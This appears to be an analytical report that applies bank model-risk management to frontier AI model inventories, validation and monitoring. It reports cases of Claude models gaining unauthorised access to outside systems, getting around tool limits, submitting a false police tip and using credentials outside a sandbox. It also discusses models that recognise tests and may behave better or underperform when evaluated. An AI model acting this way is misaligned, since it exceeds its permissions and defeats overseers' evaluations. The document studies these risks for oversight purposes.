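Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled an order and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

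When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started the old function, Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Trying to stop the trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so Power Peg began running on those too. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they arrived.

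A model inventory might not have prevented this. The router was trading software, which many firms would have left off the list. Even a firm that listed it would probably have dropped Power Peg, because SR 11-7 covers only recently retired models and Knight had retired this function nine years earlier. A safer rule is to keep an entry until someone deletes what it describes. At an AI developer, that rule would cover an old model that still answers requests on an internal server, and an agent's access to a database that its team no longer uses.

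Nagaraj and Lee count an agent's unused permissions when they estimate how far its actions could reach. They borrow the idea from banking, where a lender includes part of a customer's unused credit line in its exposure because customers tend to draw on their credit lines when they are in trouble. Similarly, an agent's unused permissions matter most during an attack.

### How materiality sets the depth of review

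A bank cannot examine every model on the list equally closely, so it ranks them by materiality. It can often use the size of a portfolio to measure how much business depends on a model. It must judge how important a model's purpose is, and a model that it uses to manage its financial risk generally counts for more than one that sorts marketing emails.

In SR 26-2 the agencies distinguish materiality from inherent risk, which comes from complexity, critical assumptions and poor data. A fairly simple statistical formula behind $40 billion of mortgages can therefore need more scrutiny than a neural network that decides which customers get a brochure. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter to SR 11-7, listed complexity, uncertain inputs, breadth of use and potential impact together as factors that raise model risk.

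The rating determines how much work follows. Under the guideline from OSFI, the Canadian regulator, a higher rating brings more frequent and wider reviews, more documentation, closer monitoring and approval by someone more senior. A model's autonomy can count towards its rating, and OSFI expects the institution to look at the rating again when the model's use or data change materially. Matching the work to the rating directs scarce reviewers to where they are most needed, but it makes a mistaken rating hard to discover. If staff wrongly rate a model as immaterial, nobody does the validation that might have revealed the mistake.

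### Choosing what to list

The coding agent's entry in the table describes one use of one AI model with one set of tools. The same AI model may also be running in a public chatbot and many other places, and it isn't obvious how many entries it should have. Under SR 11-7's sensible test, a variation of a model gets its own entry, with cross-references to the others, if it warrants its own validation.

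The natural place to start an inventory is with the trained weights. A developer has only a few sets that matter, and the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks mostly concern what a trained model can do. Anyone who steals the weights also gets those capabilities, so every set near a threshold needs an entry, whatever the company uses it for. But a developer that validated the weights for use as a chatbot would learn little about whether they were safe to run with access to company servers.

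During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. Some of these should be listed even though they are unfinished. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Listing every checkpoint would make the important ones hard to find, so a workable rule might be to list a checkpoint as soon as someone gives it tools, or when tests suggest that it is near a capability threshold.

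Fine-tuned variants are models that the developer or a customer has trained further on extra data, which can change what they will do. Developers also run versions with fewer protections. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the models lacked the released versions' cyber safeguards, which is standard for that kind of test. An entry that gave only the product's name would not have shown that difference. Customers may create too many variants to validate one by one, so the developer would have to list and validate the fine-tuning service instead, including its limits on what customers can train for.

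The model inventory needs to include internal deployments because a developer may use an AI model for its own research or programming well before it sells access. A list of products would miss that period, when loss of control may be a greater danger than misuse by customers.

Nagaraj and Lee would list agents in a register, with separate, version-controlled entries for the components agents share, such as the underlying AI model, prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search. When one of these changes, staff can find every agent that depends on it. An agent would need fresh validation when its underlying model has a new version, even if the agent's owner had changed nothing.

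Agents are difficult to inventory because they can start other agents, which may exist for only a few minutes. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents like the four above, it covered about 481 million transcripts of AI activity, too many for an inventory to have an entry for each. The company would have to list each configuration, meaning a particular AI model with particular tools and permissions, and keep logs of the individual runs.

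A bank-style inventory suits openly released weights least. When a Canadian bank retires a model, OSFI expects it to warn the people affected, keep a copy for a time as a fallback and watch for after-effects. A developer that has published its weights can do all of that, but strangers will still be running their own copies. The developer can't enforce its "limits on use" on those copies, or on stolen weights. It therefore has to rank the weights before releasing them, assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards and add tools.

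A developer probably needs two linked lists. One would hold weights, including checkpoints, variants and released copies, ranked by what people could do with them outside the company's control. The other would hold deployments, ranked by what each can reach and whether anyone could undo the damage. Keeping two lists is more work than keeping a bank's single inventory, but the cross-references that SR 11-7 already calls for would provide most of the links between them.

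### What developers disclose about internal use

Outsiders can see only parts of such lists. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and, with each model release, a system card describing tests and safeguards, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It has also started to publish more standalone reports on how its models behave. These documents are useful, but none is an inventory of internal deployments, and no frontier developer appears to publish one.

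California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's emergency services office, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and they give the state much less information than a list of the models each developer is running would. Bank examiners, by contrast, can ask for a bank's whole model inventory and choose which entries to examine.

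### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduced a framework to help its examiners judge generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence and doesn't imply that a system exceeds human ability.

The framework suggests ranking a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated AI model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's client summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists other factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how broad the system's permissions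 are and what else depends on it. A bank may rank each use before deployment and again after a material change.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent approves bad loans, the bank adds the damage to its credit risk, and the people who already manage credit risk deal with it. This works because a bank has a category for nearly everything an agent could do to it. A frontier developer that copied the arrangement might find that no existing department covered an engineered epidemic, and would then need to create a separate category for AI risk.

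As Morrison Foerster notes, the framework also sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, although banks can learn from it what examiners may ask about.

The ranking method suits agents better than some kinds of misuse. Suppose a chatbot explains to a user how to overcome a problem in making a pathogen. The chatbot has taken no action, and a person decides what to do with the answer, so the system would appear safe on transfer of agency and human involvement. It would rank high only on potential consequences, which the developer could not assess without knowing how capable the AI model was. For weapons misuse, sophistication is part of the danger, so a developer that ignored it would rank its AI models inaccurately.

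### Ranking by expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee quantify a similar ranking with an expected-harm formula, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and takes 1,000 steps before anyone reviews its work.

A long task can be risky even when each step is almost perfectly safe. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful action.

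Nagaraj and Lee calculate severity by multiplying the size of the harm by 1 minus its recoverability. Recoverability is the chance that somebody notices the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose a harmful action by a payments agent would cost $500 per account. If there is an 80% chance of noticing in time and a 50% chance of then getting the money back, recoverability is 40% and severity is $300. With a reach of 2,000 accounts, expected harm is 0.095 × $300 × 2,000, or about $57,000.

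By comparison, a drafting assistant built on a much more capable AI model has the same *h*, but an employee reads its work after every 10 steps, so the probability is about 0.1%. If a bad memo would do $1,000 of irreversible damage, and the assistant can spoil only one memo at a time, expected harm is about $1. This result is consistent with the OCC's view that the payments agent deserves the attention.

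These figures cover one stretch of work between reviews, which can mislead anyone comparing agents. If someone reviewed the payments agent every 100 steps, the probability of a harmful action would fall to about 1% per stretch, but the chance of one over the same 1,000 steps would still be 9.5%. More frequent review reduces harm only if the reviewer catches the damage early enough to limit it, or stops an agent that has started to go wrong. A fair ranking would compare agents over a whole day's work.

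A more basic problem with the formula is that nobody knows *h* for catastrophic harm. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating it an unsolved problem, partly because attackers work to make past frequencies useless. If the estimate of *h* could be wrong by a factor of 100, so could the formula's result. Severity and reach are often easier to judge, at least for a deployment whose permissions the company controls, which is a good reason to rank by consequences first.

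Nagaraj and Lee also object to combining all harms into one figure. They see no defensible way to convert between dollars, exposed customer records and rule breaches, so they would give each agent in the register a separate profile for each kind of harm. An agent could then rank low for financial loss and high for exposed data.

### Risk matrices

Many firms avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of impact along the other. Staff put each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour gives its priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these grids can rank risks wrongly even when everyone fills them in honestly.

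The poor resolution Cox criticizes is an especially serious problem for catastrophes. Suppose the top impact grade is "over $1 billion". A $2 billion loss and a $2 trillion loss get the same grade, and if they are equally likely, they land in the same cell, even though the expected harm from the second is a thousand times greater. A bank may not care about the difference, since it might not survive either loss, but everyone else has good reason to. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has the same limitation if used for ranking, because it covers both an event that kills 5,000 people and one that kills 500 million.

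A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. For example, a two-by-two grid might grade likelihood as high above 50% and loss as high above $50 million. A 60% chance of losing $10 million gets one high grade and ranks as medium, while a 40% chance of losing $40 million gets none and ranks as low. The grid therefore puts an expected loss of $6 million ahead of one of $16 million. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when likelihood falls as impact rises, a pattern that is common among the risks a catastrophe programme has to rank.

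A developer could limit both problems by making each grade cover a factor of ten and having no top grade. Instead of looking up a colour, staff would add the two grade numbers, which is roughly the same as multiplying likelihood by impact. They would still be guessing at the likelihood, but the grid would no longer add large errors.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's report on unintended actions, published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal use. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said the cases it had found so far had minimal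 real-world impact and were much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents.

One case from July involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model that was by then several generations behind Anthropic's best. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

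An inventory ranked by capability would have put Haiku 4.5 near the bottom. It was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon or to automate much research, so reviewers would reasonably have spent their time on larger models. But filling in a police form takes very little skill, and the system could do it because it had access to the live web and nobody had to approve what it submitted. A ranking by transfer of agency and human oversight would have placed it higher.

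Even that ranking depends on accurate entries. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's evaluation partner had built tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. An inventory based on the design would have listed all four as having no internet access. Someone would have had to test the connection and record the result, much as a bank's auditors compare its inventory with what is actually running.

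Anthropic was also slow to find the incidents because it had no reliable record of which tests could reach the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found in them the fourth incident, which dated from January. The wider search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, found nothing else as serious.

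Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The rule covers small AI models as well as large ones, so it applies even if a model has been ranked incorrectly, but someone still has to check that the access is off.

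## Validating a model before and during use

Once a bank has ranked its models, validators start with the highest-ranked ones. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies divide validation into an assessment of conceptual soundness, a comparison of the model's outputs with real outcomes, and ongoing monitoring. Validators can do all three for a credit-scoring model without much trouble. A frontier AI model's ability to help somebody make a weapon is harder to check this way, although developers do something similar for each part.

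### A credit score under validation

The validator first looks at the design. Suppose the score uses income, debts, missed payments and length of credit history. The validator asks why each of these should predict default and whether it moves the estimated risk in a sensible direction. If more missed payments lower the estimated risk, something is probably wrong with the data, and the bank can't use the model until the developers can explain the result.

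Some design faults make a model look excellent on old data. For example, developers might include the number of calls each borrower received from the bank's collections department. This would predict past defaults almost perfectly, because the bank only calls people who have stopped paying. But new applicants have had no calls, so the variable can't help the bank decide whether to lend to them. A validator who found it would refuse to approve the model.

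The validator then compares estimates with outcomes. Nobody wants to wait two years to see who defaults, so the developers test the score on borrowers they left out of the original fitting, preferably from a later period. If the score gave 10,000 of them a 4% chance of default each, about 400 should have defaulted. Were the defaults independent, chance alone would usually keep the count between about 360 and 440. A count of 520 would be far outside that range, and the bank would have to recalibrate the score or rebuild it. (Defaults are not really independent, because a recession causes many at once, so a sensible validator allows a wider range.)

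After a bank approves a model, staff watch for changes in who is applying. Many banks use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each risk band today with the share when the developers built the score. For each band, staff subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of these products. If the low, middle and high risk bands once held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 25%, 30% and 45%, the index is 0.38. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The score might still be accurate, but the bank can no longer rely on the old tests to show that. In the agencies' terms, the model may need an overlay (a manual correction to its output) or redevelopment.

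### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio whose risk model its own validation specialists had just approved. The bank published its account in *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later published a harsher one, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

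JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the trader behind them the London Whale. The bank limited the office's risk partly by capping its value at risk (VaR), the daily loss it should exceed on only a small, set share of days (5% at JPMorgan).

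CIO staff thought their VaR model overstated the risk, and the bank also needed a model that suited upcoming changes to international capital rules. A quantitative expert in London built a new one and submitted it to the bank's Model Review Group in late November 2011. In January 2012, before the group had finished its review, the CIO's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million until the end of the month. CIO staff expected the new model to cut their VaR by 44%, and they pressed the reviewers to finish.

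The Model Review Group let the CIO start using the model on 30 January. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. JPMorgan's task force found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up because of the pressure, and that they may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws as a result.

The reviewers had seen some flaws. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) recounts from the task force's appendix that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The model also kept the prices of rarely traded instruments the same from day to day, which made those instruments look less volatile than they were. The reviewers approved the model but told the CIO to automate the calculation and fix the pricing. When they went back after the losses, they found that nobody had automated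 the calculation.

They also found an error in a formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet gave 4 ÷ 204, or 2.0%, instead of 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered VaR.

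In the first three months of 2012, traders increased the face value of the portfolio's contracts from $51 billion to $157 billion. In May the bank announced large losses, went back to its old VaR model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

SR 11-7, which limits the use of defective models and warns about spreadsheets, had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan's CIO put the model into full use. The bank's own reviewers had also set conditions, but the CIO had not met them, and no one checked whether it had. The reviewers compared the model's forecasts with actual gains and losses only to a limited extent, because the CIO lacked much of the data.

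The spreadsheet error did not cause the loss by itself. The CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate subcommittee, and the traders kept adding positions. A different risk measure, which the bank was introducing for the new capital rules, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but the portfolio lost almost exactly that much.

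Kwak points out that the opposite error would not have lasted. If the spreadsheet had doubled the measured volatility, the traders would have hit their risk limits and somebody would have checked the formulas. Kwak concludes that banks' VaR figures are probably too low in general. A single case can't establish that, but bank staff do have more incentive to look for errors that overstate risk than for errors that understate it, and the reception of the $6.3 billion projection is consistent with this.

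An AI developer faces the same incentive. If faulty test software made a new model look able to design a pathogen, the developer would stop the launch and search for the fault. If a tool crashed halfway through every task, making the model look harmless, the developer would probably go ahead with the launch. Reviewers could protect against this by reading a sample of the model's failed attempts to check that it failed because the tasks were too hard.

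### Intended use

Every part of the credit score's validation depended on knowing the score's purpose. If an AI model will draft contracts for one customer and repair software for another, its developer can hardly write the kind of purpose statement a bank writes.

Even a good statement would not be enough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers must also identify unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what an AI model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other systems it interacts with. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

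Frontier developers avoid some of this difficulty by validating models against forbidden uses. A capability threshold, such as significant help with a known biological weapon, is specific enough to test. Developers of a bank's credit score have every reason to get the best out of it, because it passes validation by performing well. But an AI model passes a dangerous-capability test by performing badly, so testers get a more reassuring result if they make only a half-hearted attempt to draw out the capability. A validator therefore has to review how hard the testers tried as well as the model's score.

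### Conceptual soundness and safety cases

A bank's validator can read a credit score's formula and question each variable. An AI model has billions or trillions of numerical weights, which are fitted to data during training, and nobody chooses what each one should do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers lack a complete blueprint, derived from first principles, of the system's internal logic. This makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of a machine built to a design.

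Interpretability researchers try to recover some of that logic. They look for patterns of activity inside an AI model that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Touzet and colleagues consider the results limited so far. A validator might learn that a model represents a concept but still be unable to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

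In SR 26-2, the bank guidance, the agencies accept that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. But they were writing about models whose outputs can usually be compared with later outcomes. Validation for catastrophic harm would have to rely much more on the design review.

Some developers and researchers therefore use safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have relied on them for decades. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

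A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence could support each one. For example, a developer might claim that releasing an AI model will not make a biological attack by a novice significantly more likely. The developer can defend this by showing that the model cannot give useful help even when experts try hard to get it. If the model can help, the developer has to argue instead that filters will block dangerous requests, staff will notice people who keep trying to get past the filters, and nobody will steal the weights and run them without filters. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately. If the evidence about theft is weak and nothing else addresses that risk, the argument fails and the reviewer should withhold approval.

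Good tests can directly support the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, so that argument needs little theory. Arguing that a model could cause harm but won't takes much more theory, because the reviewer has to believe that the model's good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere. Developers can rely less on the first argument as AI models become more capable.

Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. A safety case does not aim to map every route from hazard to harm, or to estimate the likelihood and severity of each outcome. They recommend that developers build the risk model first and use it as evidence in the safety case. This seems right, because reviewers tend to check the claims a safety case contains, and the danger may lie in a route its writers left out.

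### Capability evaluations as outcome data

Capability evaluations are the closest thing a developer has to a bank's count of defaults. In the simplest kind, the AI model answers difficult questions on a subject such as laboratory methods. In others, it carries out long tasks with tools, or red-teamers attack its safeguards. The most informative are often uplift trials, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another group attempts it without.

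Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, and released the model under stricter protections.

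The trial measured only plans; nobody acquired anything, and a good plan is still far from a weapon. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, though developers often present them as its output. A score doesn't show who would want to attack, what they would attack or which steps they would have to complete. Similarly, a bank that measured how well applicants understood loan contracts would have information related to default, but not the default rate. Estimating the other parts of an AI risk model is difficult enough to need separate methods.

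Tests of how an AI model behaves have the same gap. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives some of the figures. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and checked whether it would use credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

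| AI model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement on the earlier model, but a bank's validator would still ask what rate counts as a pass. A rate of 3.1% might be tolerable for a customer-service agent with access to very little, but for an agent that can reach the developer's own weights, it would mean about three attempts in every hundred such situations. The figure also comes from scenarios that Anthropic constructed, and nobody knows how often real work resembles them.

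Developers do observe some real outcomes. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents and the false tip to the Philadelphia police affected people outside the laboratory who had not agreed to take part in a test. Validators can use such cases to check whether earlier evaluations predicted that kind of behaviour. But these harms were small, and using them to judge catastrophic risk assumes that small and catastrophic harms have the same causes.

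### Monitoring after release

A credit-scoring model usually becomes less accurate after approval because the borrowers change. An AI model can become more dangerous even if its weights stay the same, because users discover better prompts and connect it to new tools. Monitoring therefore has to include repeating the original capability evaluations with the best methods found since. A developer that only monitors for misuse could miss that the original approval is no longer justified.

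Developers also monitor use directly, with software that scans requests and answers for signs of weapons work or hacking. Staff investigate, close accounts and tighten filters. This monitoring is often faster than a bank's, because a developer can sometimes spot a dangerous request within seconds, while a lender needs months to see that defaults are rising.

Fast monitoring helps only if someone can still prevent or undo the harm. Nagaraj and Lee divide harmful events into reversible and irreversible ones, and suppose that monitoring cannot intercept the irreversible ones. They prove that the chance of an irreversible disaster then depends only on how often such events arise, whatever the monitoring policy. If reversible failures happen at a rate of 10% a year and irreversible ones at 0.1%, perfect monitoring could deal with all the reversible failures but would not change the 0.1% rate.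 Only measures taken beforehand, such as removing a capability or an access right, would reduce that rate.

The conclusion is close to the assumption, which doesn't always hold. A filter that checks an answer before the user sees it can stop irreversible harm, although one could reasonably call that prevention. The result applies best to an alert that reaches staff the next morning. By then a customer may have the instructions, and closing the account won't take them back. By contrast, a bank that discovers a faulty credit score late has usually made some more bad loans, which is expensive but survivable.

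Nagaraj and Lee add that monitoring becomes less effective as attackers improve, so a firm has to keep rebuilding it, whereas a capability that a developer has really removed stays removed. This favours prevention for the worst harms, but it assumes that the developer can tell whether the capability is gone, which again depends on testing.

### When the model recognises the test

Validation assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A credit-scoring formula meets this assumption because it gives the same output for the same inputs, whoever enters them. An AI model might not, because it can respond to signs that a situation is artificial.

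The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Help Net Security noted that in Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

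Car emissions tests show how a product can behave differently when tested than in normal use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly, but its results didn't show what the cars emitted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training could produce a similar difference in an AI model without anybody intending it.

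Tests can greatly understate how often a model behaves badly if the model can recognise them. Let *a* be the share of tests in which a model recognises the test and therefore behaves well, and let *r* be its rate of bad behaviour otherwise. Testers will observe a rate of (1 − *a*) × *r*. If *r* is 5% and *a* is 96%, they will see bad behaviour in 0.2% of tests, but the rate in real use could be 5%, which is 25 times higher.

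The Institute's finding does not establish that worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it is not, or may behave the same either way. If it suspected it was being tested just as often when working with real customers, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour with them.

The finding does make improvements harder to interpret. If a newer model breaks out of its sandbox less often than an older one but also suspects tests more often, the lower rate could mean better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. The sandbox figures for Mythos 5.2 alone are not enough to tell which. A model that recognises a capability test can also perform below its real ability, which would lead the developer to set its safeguards too low.

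Researchers can investigate whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In work described in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some tests, which suggests that its suspicion had been improving its results. This is one of the more practical uses of interpretability in validation so far, though it depends on having found the right patterns. Developers can also make tests more like real work, or study records of real use, where realism is not in question.

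### Validation speed and release speed

JPMorgan's reviewers spent about two months on the VaR model in a hurried review. A thorough validation of an important bank model can easily take several months. The bank may then use the model for years while outcomes accumulate, so a few months at the start is a short time by comparison.

Frontier AI models are often replaced within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* in September 2026, and by November the public version was GPT-6.2 Astra. A validator who took as long as banks usually do would often finish as the next version came out. Anthropic's current pause on the general release of new advanced models gives its reviewers more time, but it is one company's exception to the normal release schedule.

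SR 26-2 says that validation generally comes before first use, but that a bank may have to use a model earlier, for example to meet an urgent business need, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This exception seems broader than the one in SR 11-7, which was mainly for missing data.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 resembled careful use of this provision. The company had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the protections as though the model had. But a developer could also misuse the provision, because nearly every launch is urgent when a competitor is about to release something. If urgency is enough, validation before use becomes optional. A bank that gets this wrong can withdraw the model and absorb the loss. A reasonable rule for AI developers would allow early use only if the harm would be reversible, and would never allow early release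 of weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

Developers have a good reply to part of this complaint about speed. They can repeat a capability test thousands of times overnight, change one detail and run it again, then do the same for every new version. A bank can't ask 10,000 borrowers to live through the same two years again with higher interest rates. It may see one serious recession in a decade, and by the next one both its customers and its products will have changed. On the amount of data and the freedom to experiment, the AI developer is clearly better off. (Uplift trials are an exception, because they need people and take days or weeks.)

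Repeating a test makes the result more precise but not more relevant. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 3.1% of 1,000 independent scenarios. The margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, and with 100,000 scenarios it falls to about 0.1. If the model recognises most of the scenarios as tests, or if they leave out the route an attacker would use, the larger experiment gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Cheap tests are most valuable when developers use them to look for such faults, for example by making scenarios gradually more realistic and checking whether the rate of misbehaviour rises.

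## Estimating events too rare to observe

Even a test that closely resembles real use may be too short to catch a rare event. Banks have worked on this problem for decades because their supervisors want to know how much a bank could lose on a very bad day and in a very bad year. Banks can check their estimates for a bad day fairly well, but their attempt to estimate losses in the worst year in a thousand went badly enough that international standard-setters withdrew the method.

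### Testing a value-at-risk model

Each evening, a bank's VaR model estimates the loss that the bank's trading portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days, say $50 million. If the bank loses more than that the next day, staff record an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions a year.

Even an accurate model can, by chance, have no days or five days when losses exceed its figure. Supervisors therefore sort the results into three zones under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international bank standards that national supervisors turn into rules. The last three columns of the table show how often a model would land in each zone if losses really exceeded its figure on 1%, 2% or 3% of days, using probabilities from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

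| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber (originally yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

Supervisors normally do nothing about a model in the green zone. In the amber zone they raise the multiplier, so the bank must hold more capital against its trading risk. In the red zone they raise it to 2.00 or forbid the bank from using the model to calculate capital. The bank has to explain every exception.

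A single cut-off would misclassify many models. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of the accurate ones and still accept 44% of those whose losses exceeded the figure twice as often as they should. The Committee admitted in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) that such tests have limited power to tell good models from bad ones. It still preferred a clear, imperfect rule to "a purely judgmental standard".

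If a bank can't calculate its VaR or its profit for a given day, that day counts as an exception under the rule. AI developers could likewise count crashed safety tests as failures, which would give them a strong reason to repair the test software.

The count does not depend on how large the losses are. A bank whose losses exceeded its $50 million figure twice would be in the green zone whether it lost $51 million or $5 billion each time. Supervisors therefore learn little about the worst days from a passed test.

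### How many clean trials a rare event needs

Testing for rarer events soon requires an impossible amount of data. Suppose *n* independent trials each have the same chance *p* of failure. The chance of no failures is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* at which that chance equals 5%, since a higher rate would make this result even less likely. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

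If a VaR model has no exceptions in 250 days, the upper bound on its exception rate is therefore about 3/250, or 1.2%. Even a year without exceptions is not quite enough to show at this level of confidence that losses exceed the VaR figure on fewer than 1% of days. In the Committee's table, a model with a true exception rate of exactly 1% still has no exceptions in 8.1% of years.

A firm would need about 3,000 years without a failure to support a claim that failures happen less than once in 1,000 years. Ten years without a failure would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%, and ChatGPT has existed for four years.

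AI developers can run far more trials than that, if a trial means one use of an AI model. But 3,000 tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. A developer could automate 3 million tests, but even if none failed, the rate could be as high as 1 in a million, or a thousand failures in a billion uses.

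The bound covers only uses that resemble the tests. If one use in 10,000 is of a kind the testers never tried, the result gives no information about 100,000 of the billion uses, and attackers look for them.

Most failures would also be harmless. If a chatbot explains a dangerous laboratory step to a curious student, the safeguard has failed but nobody is hurt. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often a failure helps someone willing and able to use the answer to do harm. The developer can't learn this by testing the chatbot more.

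### The Advanced Measurement Approach

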